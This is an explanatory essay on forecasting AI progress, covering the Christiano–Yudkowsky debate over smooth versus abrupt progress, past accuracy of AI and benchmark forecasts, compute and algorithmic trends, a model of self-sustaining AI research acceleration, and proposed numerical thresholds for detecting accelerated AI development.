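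Paul Christiano expects smooth progress because a slightly worse version of a very valuable system is usually worth something too, so somebody will probably have built it earlier. The argument depends on many people already competing to improve whatever the metric measures. He therefore thinks AlphaGo was a surprise because few people had worked on the problem, and he expects fewer such surprises as investment in AI grows. When Yudkowsky objected that the smooth metrics are not the important ones, Christiano offered to forecast others, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it.

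Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about human evolution. According to the essay, the step from monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and cities. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that general intelligence can appear abruptly. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade, as happens in a neglected field, while AI companies are looking for exactly those improvements. This is a good reply, though it assumes companies would recognise the improvements that matter before anyone had made them.

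The cases give Christiano some support. The largest measured jumps came in image recognition and Go, where few groups had seriously tried large neural networks. On METR's chart, models from the richest AI companies ran only about a year ahead of the old trend. ARC-AGI-3 fits his view less well, because companies were already spending heavily when it came out. He could answer that nobody had competed on this test before, and that the scores rose in fairly even steps on a log-odds scale. But someone had to see the scores before drawing that curve, which is Yudkowsky's complaint.

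Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on, since both expect fairly steady growth for some time. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. Because their estimates were close, either result would be only slight evidence for one man's view over the other's.

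### How well people have forecast AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed considerably, and the most common forecast put it 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise doesn't help in making these predictions.

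That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The main clue, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts forecast no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they forecast well.

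Published predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s supports this. Most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, while the best-known public forecasts of the time put it much sooner.

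Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best model then got 6.9%. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by their optimism, but Google's model Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they had forecast. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they expected 57% by mid-2022, but the best model scored 68%.

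*AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results were also far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt admits there that he and the experts he had talked to underestimated progress too. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he asks what people should and shouldn't conclude from such a miss. Two tests are a small sample, and one wave of better models can make both forecasts wrong at once.

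Forecasters did better in 2025. In a survey that began in late 2024, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found the forecasts about right for RE-Bench, the machine-learning tasks that METR uses, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test called Cybench.

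The FrontierMath forecast looks less impressive because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. That raised the record from 2% to 24%, more than half of the rise to 40.7%. For RE-Bench, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that forecasters expected models to close most of the gap to the best human performance within the year. By mid-2025, a model given 32 hours had already passed the median human expert.

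People still expect general AI to be decades away. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels on when AI would meet a demanding standard, outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. The institute also said that, judging by recent test results, its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

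So the famous forecasts of general AI predicted it too early, while forecasts of test scores often underestimated how soon they would rise. Researchers design tests around things that current models can almost do, and companies then work hard on them, so scores can rise quickly from a low start. But a forecast of general AI has to cover every skill, including ones that nobody is measuring. Lowering every forecast to correct for past overoptimism about general AI will therefore make forecasts of test scores less accurate.

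### Trend lines against expert judgement

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. Chess and Go mostly support this. Kurzweil's extrapolation came closer than Simon's judgement in chess, and Yamashita's extrapolation came closer than Coulom's judgement in Go.

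But forecasts based on trend lines can be as wrong as expert forecasts. The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark noted that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and inferred that substantial progress would require new algorithms. METR's first trend line also proved too slow, and Ajeya Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up, but not a large enough one.

MATH, unlike chess, had no long record of scores, and there was little evidence of how well different methods would work on it. In such a case, an expert who knows of an untried method or an approaching surge of investment may have better information than the trend provides. Brundage combined a trend with that kind of knowledge when he correctly favoured AlphaGo against Lee Sedol.

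### What could break the present trends

The trends in language models depend on growing budgets, because training compute has grown fourfold a year while the computing that a dollar buys has grown by only 30% a year. If larger budgets alone had to make up the difference, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $276 billion in five years. Companies can also train for longer or use their chips better, but both options have limits too. Without larger budgets, longer training or better use of chips, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost nine years instead of 20 months.

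A shortage of chips or electricity would have much the same effect even if the money were available. Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. Ho and his colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given loss 2.7-fold a year. Together with cheaper chips, they would still have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, compared with 11 now. On the logarithmic scale that matters for loss, that is about half the present pace. Progress could be slower still if some gains from new algorithms appear only in larger models.

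Developers can also choose to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks on safety grounds, and in September it paused training of its most capable models without setting a date to resume. A two-week delay would hardly show on METR's chart. Even if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, the delay would make it only about 10% shorter, well within the measurement error. A year's pause by all the leading companies would be obvious on the chart, but if only one company paused, another might set the record instead.

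AI could also speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when progress would keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. For this to happen in his model, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit progress. It also has to do more research with each unit of compute, because a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

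Both kinds of improvement have to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares two yearly growth rates:

return = growth in AI's efficiency / growth in research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

These are logarithmic rates, so 0.92 means the same compute does about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. A return of 1.07 means each doubling of the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the process going. The return for automating tasks is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli derives it partly from METR's time horizons, estimating that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

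An acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. This happened in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it only reflects how much the published estimates vary. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

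The estimate for taking over tasks seems too generous. It assumes an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, whereas METR found that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. The model also leaves out the compute needed to train new systems and run experiments. If researchers have to wait for experiments, AI progress could slow even with both returns above 1.

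Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in one number has enormous consequences. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, less than 0.005% remain after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so its contribution will grow gradually.

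In Tadepalli's model, crossing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration matters in the long run but would be hard to notice at first. Doubling all the research done so far eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5% if the return is 1.07, but doubles it if the return is 2. The acceleration could therefore begin as a slight bend in the curve, well within the error of current measurements.

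### Numerical tests for a break

Christiano has proposed a test for the whole economy. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. This test would give little warning, because the economy would already be changing extremely fast by the time the result was known.

AI companies have set thresholds closer to the research itself. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. OpenAI's is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the two can amount to the same extra progress. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at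 five times the usual speed produce 15 months. Both are one year more than usual.

They propose a common test: progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend, over at least three months. The metric is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rate of progress between two of a company's models is

r = (new score − old score) / time between releases.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on the company's version of the index, and Mythos Preview scored 161 when it came out 134 days later, a gain of 43.6 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos would have had to gain 30 points instead of 16 to cross the threshold. Its actual gain put Anthropic about seven months ahead of the old trend.

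Anterola and colleagues have good reason to keep the baseline fixed. If they updated it with every new model, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the test might never detect the acceleration. But their baseline comes from only two models, and choosing a different pair could change the ratio considerably.

The test can't establish why progress sped up, since a large increase in compute could produce the same result. It also can't show whether Mythos itself speeds up research, because the researchers who built Mythos didn't have it to help them. Any such effect will appear only in later models.

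The formula also uses only the first and last scores. A company could make ordinary progress for four months, release one model that gained 30 points, and cross the threshold without any lasting change in its rate of progress. Analysts would need results from the next few models to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration.
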